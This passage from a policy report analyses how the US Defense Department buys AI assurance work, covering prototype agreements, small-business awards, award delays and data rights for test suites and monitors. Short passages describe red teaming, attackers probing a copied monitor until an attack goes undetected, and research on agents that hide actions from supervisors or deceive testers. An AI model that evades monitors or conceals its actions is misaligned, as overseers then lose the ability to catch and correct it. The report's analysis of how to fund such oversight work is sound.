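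CDAO uses the blanket purchase agreement to offer other DOD offices services including test planning, building data sets and independent checks of a finished system. An office that wants a single red-team report can order one without having to describe it as a prototype. Some of DOD's spending on AI assurance therefore probably goes through these orders and doesn't appear in any count of OTAs.

Scale's prototype work led to a much bigger agreement, a five-year production OTA that CDAO signed in September 2025 with a $100 million ceiling. In May 2026 CDAO raised the ceiling to $500 million, as Harris (2026) announced in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*. Any part of DOD can use the agreement without a new competition. It mostly covers capability, such as labeled data and software that helps intelligence analysts make decisions, but two of the platforms also let users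 test models. DOD should be careful about relying on Scale for both capability and testing, since a company that sells AI tools to DOD has an interest in how DOD tests them.

Scale's work evidently didn't give DOD all the tests it needed. In March 2026 DIU and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for an "evaluation harness," software that runs the same tests on any company's AI system and records the scores. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) describes the project, called MYSTIC DEPOT. The agencies also want benchmarks based on government tasks, automated red teaming, and tests of how a system performs on a poor network connection. People would do some tasks alone and some with AI, so testers could tell whether the AI helped.

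MYSTIC DEPOT is one of DOD's most ambitious attempts to buy AI assurance. The agencies asked for benchmarks that are hard to game. They used a commercial solutions opening, a competition for commercial technology that DIU normally follows with a prototype OTA. No award has been made public.

Project Ascend might be another testing purchase. In November 2024 the Joint Interoperability Test Command, which checks whether military information systems work together, gave Scale a prototype OTA. Federal Compass' *PROJECT ASCEND PROTOTYPE OTHER TRANSACTION AUTHORITY (OTA)* lists $1 million in commitments and a ceiling of $1.3 million. Govly's *Project Ascend OTA Contract Awarded to Scale AI, Inc* lists an award of $1.26 million and a ceiling of $2.07 million. Neither listing specifies what Scale was to build, and Govly presents its description as a guess. The buyer's job makes testing plausible,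 but Scale sells several other products, so counting Ascend as assurance would require better evidence.

CDAO has also taken an interest in tests by ordinary users. *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* (Fox) reports that in a pilot with Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three language models for use in military medicine. The contracting instrument is unclear, but it would be useful to know because this is the only purchase described here in which a small nonprofit led the testing.

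### Two calls with no visible result

CDAO has twice asked for help with assurance in a broader sense. One call was for a portal where DOD staff could manage AI assurance tools and monitor how AI systems perform. Bidders also had to propose a brand identity and a media campaign for the portal, according to Potomac Officers Club's *CDAO Seeking Industry Proposals on AI Assurance, Digital Marketing System*. The other call, in June 2024, was for a company to map DOD's existing rules for governing AI, find the gaps and help fill them. Companies had until June 17 to respond, less than two weeks after the call appeared, according to Petersen (2024) in *CDAO Seeks Industry Partner for AI Governance Mechanism Assessment & Implementation*.

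CDAO planned to use prototype OTAs for both, but no award from either is public. CDAO may have dropped them or signed agreements without announcing them. Its web page on AI assurance still read "coming soon" in January 2026, which is some evidence against a successful public portal.

The governance call also stretches the definition of a prototype. A company that maps rules and writes a roadmap is doing consulting, although an agency could describe the result as a new business process. It would be hard to define success for such a prototype in advance.

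### Monitoring the Navy's underwater drones

The clearest success came from a DIU project called AMMO. The Navy uses underwater drones with AI models that pick out threats such as mines, and a model trained in one place may do badly in another. In the fall of 2022, DIU signed prototype agreements with five companies for software to track, update and redeploy these models. Federal Compass lists $2.6 million for one of the companies, Arize AI, and DOD committed all of it. Arize's part was the closest to assurance. Its software monitors a model and its data, and DIU's *Arize Ai* page explains that the software groups similar data so that developers can spot new kinds of target sooner.

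ExecutiveBiz reported that DIU and the Navy decided all five prototypes had succeeded and could move into production. One of the companies, Domino Data Lab, won a $16.5 million follow-on deal in April 2025 and is working with the other four, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025).

In this project, DOD paid for prototypes, judged them and then bought more. Monitoring was only part of the package, though, and the Navy had an unusually practical reason to want it, because a drone that misses mines fails at its task. The project is good evidence that DOD will buy assurance built into a tool that helps with a mission, but much weaker evidence that it would buy a study of a model's hidden flaws.

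### The SBIR awards

The largest known SBIR purchase of AI assurance was the Air Force's Trusted AI pitch day in July 2021. The Air Force planned to award more than $18 million to small firms for AI that was "safe, secure, robust, capable, and effective," according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Trusted AI at Scale*. Under the topic on assurance, firms first sent written proposals, and those that passed could pitch to evaluators (HigherGov's copy of the topic). Another topic covered ways to measure people's trust in AI, with up to $1.5 million per award and 18 months to finish (HigherGov). A third was for AI whose decisions people could understand (HigherGov's *Explainable Decision-Making Pitch Day for Trusted AI*).

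These were conventional topics, but broad enough to let firms choose a method. $18 million would pay for 12 to 18 awards of $1 million to $1.5 million each. The table includes awards to two of the winners, ObjectSecurity and EDAptive, and other SBIR awards for AI assurance.

The figures for CalypsoAI and EDAptive come from Inknowvation's *Secure AI* and *SEAMLESS*. HiddenLayer (2023) announced its own award, and ObjectSecurity announced two of its own (2021, 2025). Unmanned Systems Technology reported ResilienX's award.

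| Firm | Award | Date | Amount | Promised result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalypsoAI | Air Force Phase I | December 2019 | $49,983 | A way to attack and assess AI models automatically |
| CalypsoAI | Air Force Phase II | August 2020 | $3.25 million | A version of its testing software for the Air Force |
| ObjectSecurity | Air Force Phase II | July 2021 | Not announced | Security tools for teams developing AI |
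| EDAptive | Air Force direct-to-Phase-II | December 2021 | $999,855 | A tool that finds weaknesses in an AI system and ranks the risks |
| HiddenLayer | Air Force direct-to-Phase-II | October 2023 | $1.25 million | Its commercial AI security software, adapted for the Air Force |
| ObjectSecurity | NIST Phase I | August 2025 | Not announced | A trial system for explaining and moderating language models' output |
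| ResilienX | Air Force Phase I, open topic | June 2026 | Not announced | A monitor that warns when a drone's AI model becomes unreliable |

The two awards since 2025 are examples rather than a full count, and there are probably others for testing language models and AI agents.

The routes can overlap. The CalypsoAI award was probably an OTA paid with SBIR money, because its Phase II award number, FA8649-20-9-9065, has a 9 in the position where DOD's OTA numbers have a 9. EDAptive's number has a C there, the usual code for a contract. DARPA's standard form for SBIR-funded OTAs is a sample Phase II agreement written as a prototype OTA (DARPA, 2023).

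In late 2023 the Air Force issued a topic that was further from a finished product, seeking ways to protect AI models from doctored inputs, corrupted training data and attempts to copy the model. The topic, reproduced in HigherGov's *Securing AI/ML Models Against Adversarial Threats for Advanced Command and Control*, also required firms to study how much computing each defense needs compared with how well it works. This is a research question whose answer would be useful well beyond the Air Force. But only firms that had already done their own feasibility work could apply, and the winners aren't listed.

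### What became of the firms

CalypsoAI did best commercially. F5, a large network and security software company, agreed in September 2025 to buy it for $180 million, more than four times what CalypsoAI had raised, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025). F5 completed the purchase and planned to add CalypsoAI's red teaming and threat detection to its own products (Frontier Enterprise's *F5 wraps up US$180M acquisition of CalypsoAI*).

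The $3.3 million from the Air Force probably helped CalypsoAI when it was small, but the company might have found the market that interested F5 anyway. In 2020, before chatbots were widely used, the Air Force paid for a toolkit for developing and testing AI models, whereas F5 wanted protection for companies using generative AI and agents. The sale to F5 also doesn't show whether the Air Force ever used the toolkit.

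HiddenLayer still sells AI security software and has announced a role in Prometheus, a $60 million Department of Energy initiative. ObjectSecurity now sells FortiLayer, a platform that checks AI models for weaknesses. Its 2021 award may have contributed to that product, since both deal with security during development. There is no public information about what happened to EDAptive's tool after the award ended in June 2023. It is too early to judge ResilienX.

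The award records and announcements for these five firms show no Phase III contract. One may still exist, because Congress told agencies only this year to record Phase III awards properly. But companies usually announce large government sales, so the lack of an announcement is mildly discouraging.

A Phase III contract still wouldn't prove that a tool worked. It would be most useful to know whether the tool found a serious flaw in an Air Force model, or whether the Air Force delayed or changed a system because of it, but no such result is public for any of these awards. Some of that secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy could exploit the details, but the Air Force could publish how many flaws a tool found without describing them.

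### The $200 million agreements

In the summer of 2025, DOD's CDAO used the same kind of OTA to buy capability from four companies that make frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. Its agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each had a $200 million ceiling. According to CDAO (2025), the agreements were mainly for developing "agentic AI workflows," in which AI systems carry out multi-step tasks.

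These agreements have so far been smaller than their ceilings suggest. DOD committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing (Breaking Defense, 2025). The total was still about $2 million in March 2026, although DOD had extended the agreement to June 2027 (HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*). Anthropic's agreement also started with about $2 million (HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*). DOD may have spent more on these companies' models elsewhere. For example, Anthropic's models were already running on classified networks through the software company Palantir.

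The agreements included a little assurance work. Anthropic said it would help defense experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI and reduce the danger. How much DOD planned to spend on this work isn't public. The relationship broke down after DOD and Anthropic disagreed over limits on how DOD could use the models. By September 2026, DOD had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models, a senior official told reporters (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

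Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, objected that proper testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the four agreements allowed. Khlaaf also pointed out that DOD had recently halved its operational testing office. DOD could answer that these were prototypes, which it could test further before relying on them, but it didn't ask for the MYSTIC DEPOT harness until eight months after signing the last agreement. It would have been better to buy the tests first, or at least at the same time, because an agency that already depends on a model will find it harder to act on a bad result.

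### How much was safety research

Five known purchases have both a published amount and a clear assurance purpose: GUARD, Arize's agreement, and the SBIR awards to CalypsoAI, EDAptive and HiddenLayer. Together they are worth about $14 million. Adding all of the Navy follow-on and the whole budget for the 2021 pitch day brings the total to about $48 million over roughly six years. The ceilings of the four frontier AI agreements add up to $800 million, about 17 times as much.

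This comparison exaggerates the gap in actual spending, because the published records show most of the $800 million as uncommitted. It also leaves out classified work, unannounced SBIR awards and orders under the testing purchase agreement. DARPA's SABER and AIQ programs would raise the total too, but it isn't clear how much of their money went through OTAs. Nobody tracks this category of spending, and the $48 million is best treated as a rough minimum.

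Most of the identified money went to tools and security products. The SBIR firms mainly aimed to protect models from outside attackers or to find weaknesses before deployment. ResilienX and the Navy's suppliers watch for models that become unreliable as their surroundings change. These are real problems for DOD, and firms can also sell the tools to banks and hospitals.

Less of the research was on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. ObjectSecurity's NIST project is the closest match, because the company plans to analyze a language model's internal components to explain its output, but it is only a Phase I study. GUARD applies methods for explaining neural networks to the behavior of autonomous systems. CLARA is instead an attempt to build systems that are easier to explain from the start.

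None of these purchases was mainly about dangerous capabilities, such as how much a model could help someone make a chemical weapon. The government does study such capabilities, but its AI testing center at NIST does much of that work itself and didn't pay Scale for DualChem. None of the purchases focused on alignment either, which is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intended. GUARD comes closest because it looks for harmful behavior that arises without an attacker, but its public description doesn't mention models that deceive their testers or resist correction.

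The age of the awards explains part of this, since CalypsoAI, EDAptive and the other pitch-day firms won theirs before capable AI agents existed, when doctored images were the obvious worry. The funding routes probably explain more. SBIR evaluators look for a product that someone will buy, and a prototype OTA has to help DOD's people or systems. A general study of why models deceive their users doesn't easily meet either requirement, even if it would help every later test.

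Alignment researchers could still use these routes if they turned part of their work into a tool. DOD plans to let AI agents carry out tasks on its networks, so it has good reason to want software that detects when an agent is hiding its actions from a supervisor. A lab could offer such software as a prototype, test it on agents with planted faults and publish the general method. The basic research behind it would probably still need a grant or a program like CLARA.

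## How long each route takes

Buying AI assurance research and putting it to use involves four intervals: from identifying a need to publishing a call, from the call to a signed agreement, from the agreement to a first usable result, and from that result to its adoption by other offices. Most claims about fast contracting concern only the second interval, and a fast award doesn't help much if the other three take years.

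### Before the call

The first stage is the hardest to measure. In it, DIU studies a military problem and checks that companies already sell something that might solve it. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) gives DIU's expected times for the competition and the prototype but not for this stage, which can be long. Before a project to link government and commercial satellite networks, for example, DIU officials spent years exploring the options with industry.

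An SBIR agency has to issue a call at least once a year, so a lab with a new idea may wait months for the next one. If the agency uses only conventional topics, an official must also have chosen the lab's problem as a topic. Open topics shorten the wait because officials don't have to specify the problem first. A broad call for grants or OTAs that stays open all year also shortens it.

### From call to award

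To keep its competitions quick, DIU typically asks companies for at most five pages or 15 slides at first, and only those that succeed at a later pitch have to write a full proposal. DIU aims to sign an agreement within 60 to 90 days of receiving a company's first submission. GAO found that DIU took about 172 days on average from fiscal 2016 through 2023, and that 85% of awards took longer than 90 days. The average fell to 137 days in 2021, according to Nextgov's *DIU boasts more rapid acquisition agreements but fewer new programs in 2021* (2022). It rose to 197 days in fiscal 2023, according to Edwards's *Defense Innovation Unit Transitioned 10 Commercial Prototypes to DOD Users* (2024). DIU officials told GAO that they still want to reach the target but don't expect to soon.

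Support from DOD's leaders may not shorten the wait much. DIU launched a high-priority project for small uncrewed boats in January 2024 and made three awards by that summer, according to testimony to Congress by Beck, then its director. The awards probably took five months or more.

Consortia may be faster. ATI (2019), the company that manages the consortium behind the Army's GUARD award, claimed an average of less than 90 days from a call to the start of work. But ATI sells this service, so its figure deserves less weight than GAO's.

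DOD's median time from solicitation to award for standard contracts fell from 41 days in 2019 to 32 in 2022, according to GAO figures reported by Federal News Network. These figures don't show that standard contracts are a faster way to buy research. They include orders as well as new contracts, and an office can order quickly from a supplier it has already approved. They also include routine goods and services, which are much easier to specify than research.

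The figures also count from different starting points. Federal contract records give the date of a call but not the date a proposal arrived (*Defense Acquisition Research Journal #108*). If a call stays open for a year, an office that signs a month after receiving a late proposal can appear to have taken 13 months. *Unveiling the Distinctions* (Hall and Schnepf, 2023) notes that there is little evidence comparing the results of OTAs and FAR contracts. OTAs may well be faster for the same research, but these figures can't prove it.

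The evidence on SBIR is better. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2022) covers 6,771 SBIR and STTR awards from fiscal 2021. The median time from the close of a call to the award was 151 days. Agencies signed 90% of Phase I awards on time but only 69% of Phase II awards. The deadline is 180 days for most agencies and 15 months for NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF).

GAO also recorded when agencies told firms that they had won, which helps show where the delay occurred. DARPA notified winners after 35 days on average but signed awards after 168 days, more than four months later. In the Army's SBIR program, the gap was almost seven months. NSF notified winners and signed awards at the same point, after 236 days, so its whole delay came before notification. Faster review would help NSF, but DARPA and the Army would gain more from faster contracting.

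GAO's earlier audit, *Small Business Research Programs* (2021), tested which features of an award were associated with delay. Contracts that reimburse costs were slower, and officials had previously explained that they had to review the firm's accounting system first. Fixed-price contracts and grants were on time at similar rates (78% and 74%), but the comparison is less certain because most agencies use only one of them. Milestone payments should avoid the accounting delay because they are fixed in advance, but the two sides first have to agree on the milestones, which was slow in DOE's fusion program.

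The NIH and NSF figures in the table cover only small-business awards, so they are a rough guide to how long the same agencies might take to award an ordinary research grant. Entrants in a prize competition can start work as soon as the rules are published, without negotiating individual agreements, but the results come only when the contest ends. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge took two years from its announcement to its final.

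| Route | Interval | Time | Sample | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIU prototype OTAs | Proposal to award | Average about 172 days; target 60–90 | 450 awards, fiscal 2016–2023 | GAO |
| DIU prototype OTAs | Time to award | Average 137 days | 72 awards, 2021 | Nextgov |
| DIU prototype OTAs | Time to award | Average 197 days | 90 awards, fiscal 2023 | Edwards |
| DIU prototype OTAs | Award to finished prototype | Target 12–24 months | Target only | GAO |
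| OTAs through ATI's consortia | Call to start of work | Average under 90 days, by ATI's account | Published 2019 | ATI |
| DOD contracts and orders above $250,000 | Call to award | Median 32 days | Fiscal 2022 | Federal News Network |
| SBIR and STTR, all agencies | Close of call to award | Median 151 days | 6,771 awards, fiscal 2021 | GAO |
| SBIR and STTR, Air Force | Close of call to award | Median 56 days | 1,922 awards, fiscal 2020 | GAO |
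| SBIR and STTR, Air Force | Close of call to award | Median 106 days | 1,729 awards, fiscal 2021 | GAO |
| SBIR, NIST | Close of call to award | Median 114 days | 17 awards, fiscal 2021 | GAO |
| Small-business awards, NSF | Close of call to award | Median 232 days | 496 awards, fiscal 2021 | GAO |
| Small-business awards, NIH | Close of call to award | Median 252 days | 1,225 awards, fiscal 2021 | GAO |
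| SBIR and STTR, all agencies | End of Phase I to start of Phase II | Median about 5 months | 3,935 pairs of awards, fiscal 2019–2020 | GAO |
| DOE fusion milestones | Selection to end of negotiations | About 13 months | 8 companies, 2023–2024 | American Nuclear Society |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Announcement to final | 2 years | 1 contest, 2023–2025 | DARPA |

The Air Force's median of 56 days is the shortest among the research and prototype awards in the table. The Air Force achieved it when open topics, which had small and simple Phase I awards, had largely replaced conventional ones. The following year's figure was higher partly because the Air Force was also signing awards left over from much older calls.

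### From award to usable result

An OTA does little to shorten the research itself. DIU's target for a prototype is 12 to 24 months. One company took 18 months to supply AI that identifies aircraft in camera images for Washington's air defenses, according to DIU's *FY 2023 Annual Report*. That is fast for a military system, but three generations of models might appear while a lab spent that long testing one model.

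Immature technology has also limited DOD's rapid acquisition pathway, which is meant to deliver equipment within five years. According to MeriTalk's summary of a July 2026 GAO report, seven of the eight programs GAO examined closely still had immature technology. An agency can quickly sign an agreement for a monitoring tool, but the tool will still be late if nobody knows how to detect the behavior it is meant to catch.

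SBIR adds a delay between Phase I and Phase II. If a firm waits five months for a Phase I award, works for six months and then waits another five, it starts Phase II about 16 months after the first call closed. This total adds together typical figures, so an individual firm could wait much more or less. In 22% of the cases GAO studied, the gap between phases was longer than a year.

Agencies can shorten the gap between Phase I and Phase II. The Army's SBIR program cut its median gap to six days by including options in Phase I contracts that add time and money until Phase II begins. The Energy Department's advanced research agency negotiates one award for all the phases, and one of its projects moved from one phase to the next on the same day. Firms that can go directly to Phase II avoid the gap.

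### From result to wider use

Prototype OTAs and SBIR awards can both lead to a purchase without another competition, which should shorten the wait between finished work and purchase, but the buyer still needs money. Two companies finished prototypes of a small underwater drone for the Navy in 2019, but the first production contract didn't come until 2023. DIU officials told GAO that a working prototype may go unused because the program office can't find long-term funding.

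Planning for that funding early seems to help. When DIU began a project on cyber threats in 2021, U.S. Cyber Command was ready to pay for both the prototypes and the later purchase. All four prototypes were finished by early 2023, and three had production awards by September 2024. In the Washington air defense project, $16.8 million from a special DOD fund brought the new cameras into service several years sooner. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that an assurance lab should find out who will pay for its tool before it asks how soon it can sign an agreement.

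Grant-funded research can spread faster in one respect, because if a lab publishes a method and its code, any agency can try them the same day without buying anything. Someone still has to adapt the code to the agency's systems and maintain it, and the original grant probably won't pay for that.

### The SBIR lapse

These times apply only while the program is open. Congress let SBIR and STTR expire on September 30, 2025, and they didn't return until April 13, 2026. *Congress Passes Small Business Research Reauthorization* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Senator Joni Ernst wanted reforms before renewing them, while Senator Ed Markey wanted to extend them unchanged for a year.

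Klein (2026) reports in *The Department of War's Post-Reauthorization SBIR Suite Is Live* that DOD stopped accepting new proposals and NIH closed its calls. Erin Neal, a lobbyist for SBIR firms, told Zhang that in January DOD began "threatening" to spend the reserved money on other things. Congress agreed on a compromise in March. President Trump had said that he would sign no bills until an unrelated one passed, and he took nearly a month to sign the compromise. The White House didn't explain the delay, according to MeriTalk.

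OTAs could continue during the lapse in SBIR authority because they rest on a different law. While the lapse lasted, the Army signed its GUARD agreement in January 2026, and DIU asked industry for the MYSTIC DEPOT testing software in March. Firms could generally keep working under SBIR awards they already had, and Phase III work could in principle continue because it uses non-SBIR money. But a firm finishing Phase I couldn't count on a new Phase II award to keep its staff.

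Neal said in March that the firms were "running on fumes." They had trouble switching to other DOD funding, which often requires more mature technology. A university association told Zhang that the lapse had also strained partnerships between small firms and universities and made it harder to keep early-career researchers. Before the lapse, Markey had warned that more than $1.6 billion of DOD investment would be lost or delayed, though the actual amount may have been quite different.

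The programs lapsed for 195 days, longer than the typical 151-day wait for an award. Even if a new call had opened and closed on the day the president signed the renewal, a firm that had planned to apply on the day the programs expired would typically have waited until September 2026 for its award. A large contractor can survive that wait, but a five-person assurance lab may lose the only researcher who understands its test. The renewal expires in 2031, so a lab that depends on these programs should arrange other funding before then.

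### Why a fast instrument needs skilled staff

An OTA leaves out many standard clauses, so an official has to decide what to put in their place. *Buyers' Workload and R&D Procurement Outcomes* (Giuffrida and Raiteri, 2022) provides the best evidence on what happens when such officials are overworked. Giuffrida and Raiteri checked whether each of 1,970 research contracts that the Air Force Research Laboratory awarded from 2005 through 2012 led to a patent.

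Simply comparing busy and quiet offices would be misleading, because managers may hire more officers when they expect difficult projects, which are less likely to produce patents. The researchers therefore used unexpected changes in retirement. A manager knows how many employees will become eligible to retire and hires replacements in advance. If fewer retire than expected, the office has extra staff for reasons that probably have nothing to do with the difficulty of that year's research. The researchers also compared each officer's contracts with one another, so that differences in talent between officers wouldn't distort the result.

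With the budget and number of purchases held constant, one additional officer raised the chance that a contract led to a patent by 2.5 percentage points. That is a large effect, since the average chance was only about 9% and one officer was about 3% of an office's staff. Small and inexperienced firms suffered most from overworked officers, while large, experienced firms showed no effect, probably because busy officers write vaguer contracts and new firms need more guidance.

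The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The estimate is more than ten times what a simpler analysis of the same data gives, so it depends heavily on the retirement method. People who postpone retirement are unusually experienced, and their advice to colleagues may matter as much as the lighter workload. Patents are also a poor measure of assurance research. Still, the main finding probably applies to AI assurance, where many sellers are small and the work is hard to specify. It may apply even more strongly to OTAs, which leave more for the officer to write.

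DOD has been losing staff it needs to make these awards. GAO's July 2026 assessment found that 40 of 48 weapon programs reported workforce problems, according to MeriTalk. Staff cuts affected 37 programs, and 33 had trouble hiring or keeping people. In the first half of 2025, DOD approved more than 48,000 employees, 6.3% of its workforce, for a resignation program. Some weapon programs reported heavier workloads and lost knowledge, though GAO said the long-term effects were unclear. These programs buy weapons rather than AI tests, but if DOD's AI offices have similar shortages, telling them to use more OTAs could make awards slower or worse.

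### Slow awards and new models

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). If a lab had sent DIU a proposal to test the model that day, they would have signed an agreement on November 28 at DIU's average pace. At NSF's median pace, an award would have come in late January 2027. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were already out by November 17, when the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked them first and second.

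Meeting the 90-day target would have helped only a little. The lab would have started on September 7 and had at most about ten weeks before Fable 5.2 appeared. A red-team report on one model is therefore a poor use of a new award unless the agency expects to keep that model for a long time. Some agencies will, especially on classified networks, where replacing a model takes more work, and a late report may still be valuable to them.

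A set of test questions lasts longer because the agency can run it on each new model. The questions can still leak or become too easy, and DualChem may need harder ones soon because the best models already do well on it. Monitoring tools also need updates as AI agents start to work in new ways.

A slow award does the least harm to work on methods and test infrastructure, because a six-month wait delays the benefits but doesn't eliminate them. A sound way to estimate how many hidden flaws a red team has missed should work on next year's models too. Software that runs the same tests on any company's system, which is what DIU wants from MYSTIC DEPOT, should also stay useful if someone maintains it.

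An agency that needs quick tests of particular models should sign the agreement before it knows which models it will test. It could choose two or three labs, settle the price and data rights, give the labs secure computers, and then order a test whenever a new model appears. CDAO's standing purchase agreement for AI testing already allows something like this. The agency would still wait months for the first award, but it wouldn't repeat that wait for every model.

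## Who owns, sees and may publish the results

An agency that wants to run the same tests on every new model needs permission to keep using them after the lab that wrote them finishes its work. That permission comes from the agreement's data rights, which set out what the government may do with technical data and software. The lab normally keeps ownership and gives the government a license. Permission to publish is separate, and a lab may need it even for work it owns.

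### Data rights under a FAR contract

Under the Department of Defense's version of the FAR rules, the license usually depends on who paid to develop the product. The department's *DoD IP Guidebook* (2025) matches three funding sources to three kinds of rights. The table applies these pairings to a test suite.

| Rights | Who paid for development | What DOD may do with the suite |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | The government | Run it, change it, give it to anyone or publish it |
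| Government-purpose | The government and the lab | Run it, change it and give it to another lab for government work, but not for commercial use. These rights usually become unlimited after five years |
| Limited | The lab | Use it inside the government, normally without showing it to outsiders |

For software, the narrowest category is called restricted rights, and its standard terms let DOD run the program on only one computer at a time.

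The funding rule covers products made for the government. If a company sells DOD the same monitoring software that it sells to banks, DOD normally accepts the company's commercial license. That license determines whether DOD can let an outside tester examine the software.

DOD gets unlimited rights in any study, analysis or test data that a contract specifically requires. DOD could therefore publish a red-team report it ordered, or give the report to the lab's competitors. Civilian agencies such as NIST generally get unlimited rights in data that a contractor first produces under the contract, and narrower rights in data the contractor brings to the job.

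DOD can't use these rights without the files, and it has to order their delivery separately even if it paid for all the development. An office that pays a lab to test five models but orders only a final report may have unlimited rights in test code it has never received.

A standard clause in DOD contracts bars the lab from releasing even unclassified information about the work without approval, unless the information is already public or DOD has determined that the project is fundamental research. A university group that wants to publish should ask for that determination before signing the contract.

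### Twenty years of protection under SBIR

A small firm keeps much more control over what it develops with SBIR money. For 20 years from the award, the government can use the firm's data internally but can't show it to outsiders, with a few exceptions such as support contractors who have promised confidentiality. After that, the government gets government-purpose rights. The agency can't require a firm to give up this protection to win the award.

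The rule stops an agency from paying a small firm to invent something and then handing the design to a larger rival. In AI assurance, it also hinders replication. If a firm won an award in December 2026 to build a test of whether AI agents hide their actions, DOD normally couldn't give that test to a second lab until December 2046. The firm can agree to share it sooner and has some reason to, because buyers will trust a test more if someone else has checked it. But DOD would have to negotiate this after the award.

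### Patents and the Bayh-Dole Act

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets small businesses and nonprofits, including universities, own the inventions they make with federal research money. Later presidential policy extended similar terms to large companies. The organization must report the invention to the agency, decide within two years whether to keep ownership, and apply for a patent on time. The government gets a free, permanent license to use the invention or have a contractor use it on its behalf. It also gets "march-in" rights, which let it require the owner to license the invention to others in certain cases, such as when the owner is making no real effort to use it.

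The Bayh-Dole Act applies to contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. An OTA is legally none of these, so the parties can choose different terms. They might let a company keep an invention as a trade secret instead of patenting it, or leave out march-in rights. They can also copy the Bayh-Dole terms, which a university may prefer because its patent office already knows them.

Patents matter less than data rights for most AI assurance research, because nobody can patent a list of test questions or a theorem. A new technique for detecting misbehavior might be patentable, and a lab that wants patents abroad usually has to apply before it publishes, which could delay a paper by a few months.

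### Writing the terms of an OTA

If an other transaction agreement doesn't mention data rights, the Department of Defense (DOD) can't rely on the rule that bases those rights on who funded the work. DOD warns its buyers that agreements outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation don't grant rights automatically, however much the government paid.

An OTA that doesn't specify data rights can also lead to a dispute under a later contract. Suppose DOD pays a lab $900,000 under a prototype OTA to develop a monitoring tool, then buys the finished tool under a FAR contract. The FAR funding rule doesn't count money spent under an OTA as government funding, so the lab could argue that it developed the tool privately and that DOD should get only restricted rights. The OTA therefore also needs to specify DOD's rights under any later contract.

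Copying the standard clauses is a poor solution. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF Alternate Authorities* (2024) allows officials to use FAR clauses as a starting point but strongly discourages copying them word for word. DOD's guidebook adds that drafters should avoid labels such as "government purpose rights" in an OTA, because a later official may assume the label has its usual meaning even if the parties have changed it. It would be clearer to write that DOD may give the test code to any lab it hires to evaluate a model.

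In November 2025 DOD replaced its 1993 manual on data from contractors with one that gives buyers guidance on ordering data under OTAs as well as FAR contracts, according to Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data*.

### Who gains from secrecy

Evaluation code gives a model its tasks and scores its answers. A company that hopes to sell the code many times has a reason to keep it secret, but publishing it lets outsiders find mistakes, which helps everyone who relies on the scores. Publishing the code does little harm if the questions stay secret. DOD's rights can differ between parts of an evaluation. If a lab writes questions under a DOD contract but scores the answers with a program it already built with its own money, DOD may be free to give another lab the questions but not the scoring program. DOD's buyers sometimes call this "Swiss cheese" data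 rights.

Held-out test questions have to stay secret while the test is in use, which benefits the agency and honest developers. Unlimited rights allow the agency to release the questions and don't require the lab to keep them secret, so the agreement has to add a duty of secrecy. Other researchers still need a way to judge the questions, so the lab could publish a sample and its method for writing them, then release the rest when it retires the test.

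Attack transcripts record what the testers tried and how the system responded. The organization running the system has reason to keep them secret until it has fixed the flaw, but other defenders benefit from seeing the attack early. A reasonable compromise is to let the lab publish the general technique after a fixed period, without details that apply only to a particular military system.

The developer controls access to its model, so an agency can't promise a lab access unless the agency's own license allows outside testing. It's best for the agency to settle this when it buys the model. Seeing poor results helps customers choose between models, but the developer benefits from keeping those results private.

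The lab also needs access to the version it is meant to assess. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude had safeguards that could intervene when they detected harmful activity. The version for national security users had only a limited monitor that recorded risk scores, which Anthropic couldn't see. A lab that tested only the commercial version could easily reach the wrong conclusion about the national security version.

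A trained monitor is a model that has learned to spot another system's misbehavior. An attacker with a copy can test attacks against it until one goes undetected, so the vendor and the agency both benefit from keeping the monitor secret. Publishing it would help other organizations that use AI agents, but a paper on how to train such a monitor would give them much of the benefit with less risk.

The agreement should specify who receives the monitor's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), because rules written for drawings and computer programs don't clearly cover them. It should also specify whether the vendor may train its commercial products on the government's logs, and whether DOD may retrain the monitor without the vendor. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that DOD's August 2025 guidance on intellectual property in AI programs is partly about getting the rights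 to modify and upgrade a system, sometimes without the original contractor.

Negative findings are the easiest to leave unpublished. A developer doesn't want to advertise that its model failed, an agency may already have deployed that model, and a lab gets little credit for a detection method that didn't work. But everyone else needs to know about these failures. Suppose 20 labs independently try a useless method, and each has a 5% chance of getting an impressive result by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If only labs with impressive results publish, an agency could read the published research carefully and still buy a useless tool.

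### Too few rights, or too many

Weapons programs show what can happen when an agency takes too few rights. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) covers the F/A-18 and F-35 fighters, the Littoral Combat Ship, the Stryker combat vehicle and the Virginia-class submarine. Gaps in data rights had left programs dependent on a single supplier, which officials said can raise costs and lengthen repairs. DOD has few ways to fix this once a weapon is in service. GAO recommended in 2014 that DOD write an intellectual property strategy for the F-35, and the program released one in July 2025.

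GAO chose the five systems partly because they had known problems with data rights, so the five cases don't show how common such problems are. A test suite is also far cheaper to replace than a submarine. But an agency can quickly become dependent on a testing lab. If it can't rerun the suite itself, it has to go back to the same lab and pay whatever the lab charges. If it switches to another lab's suite, it can no longer compare new models with old ones, which may be the main reason it wanted the tests.

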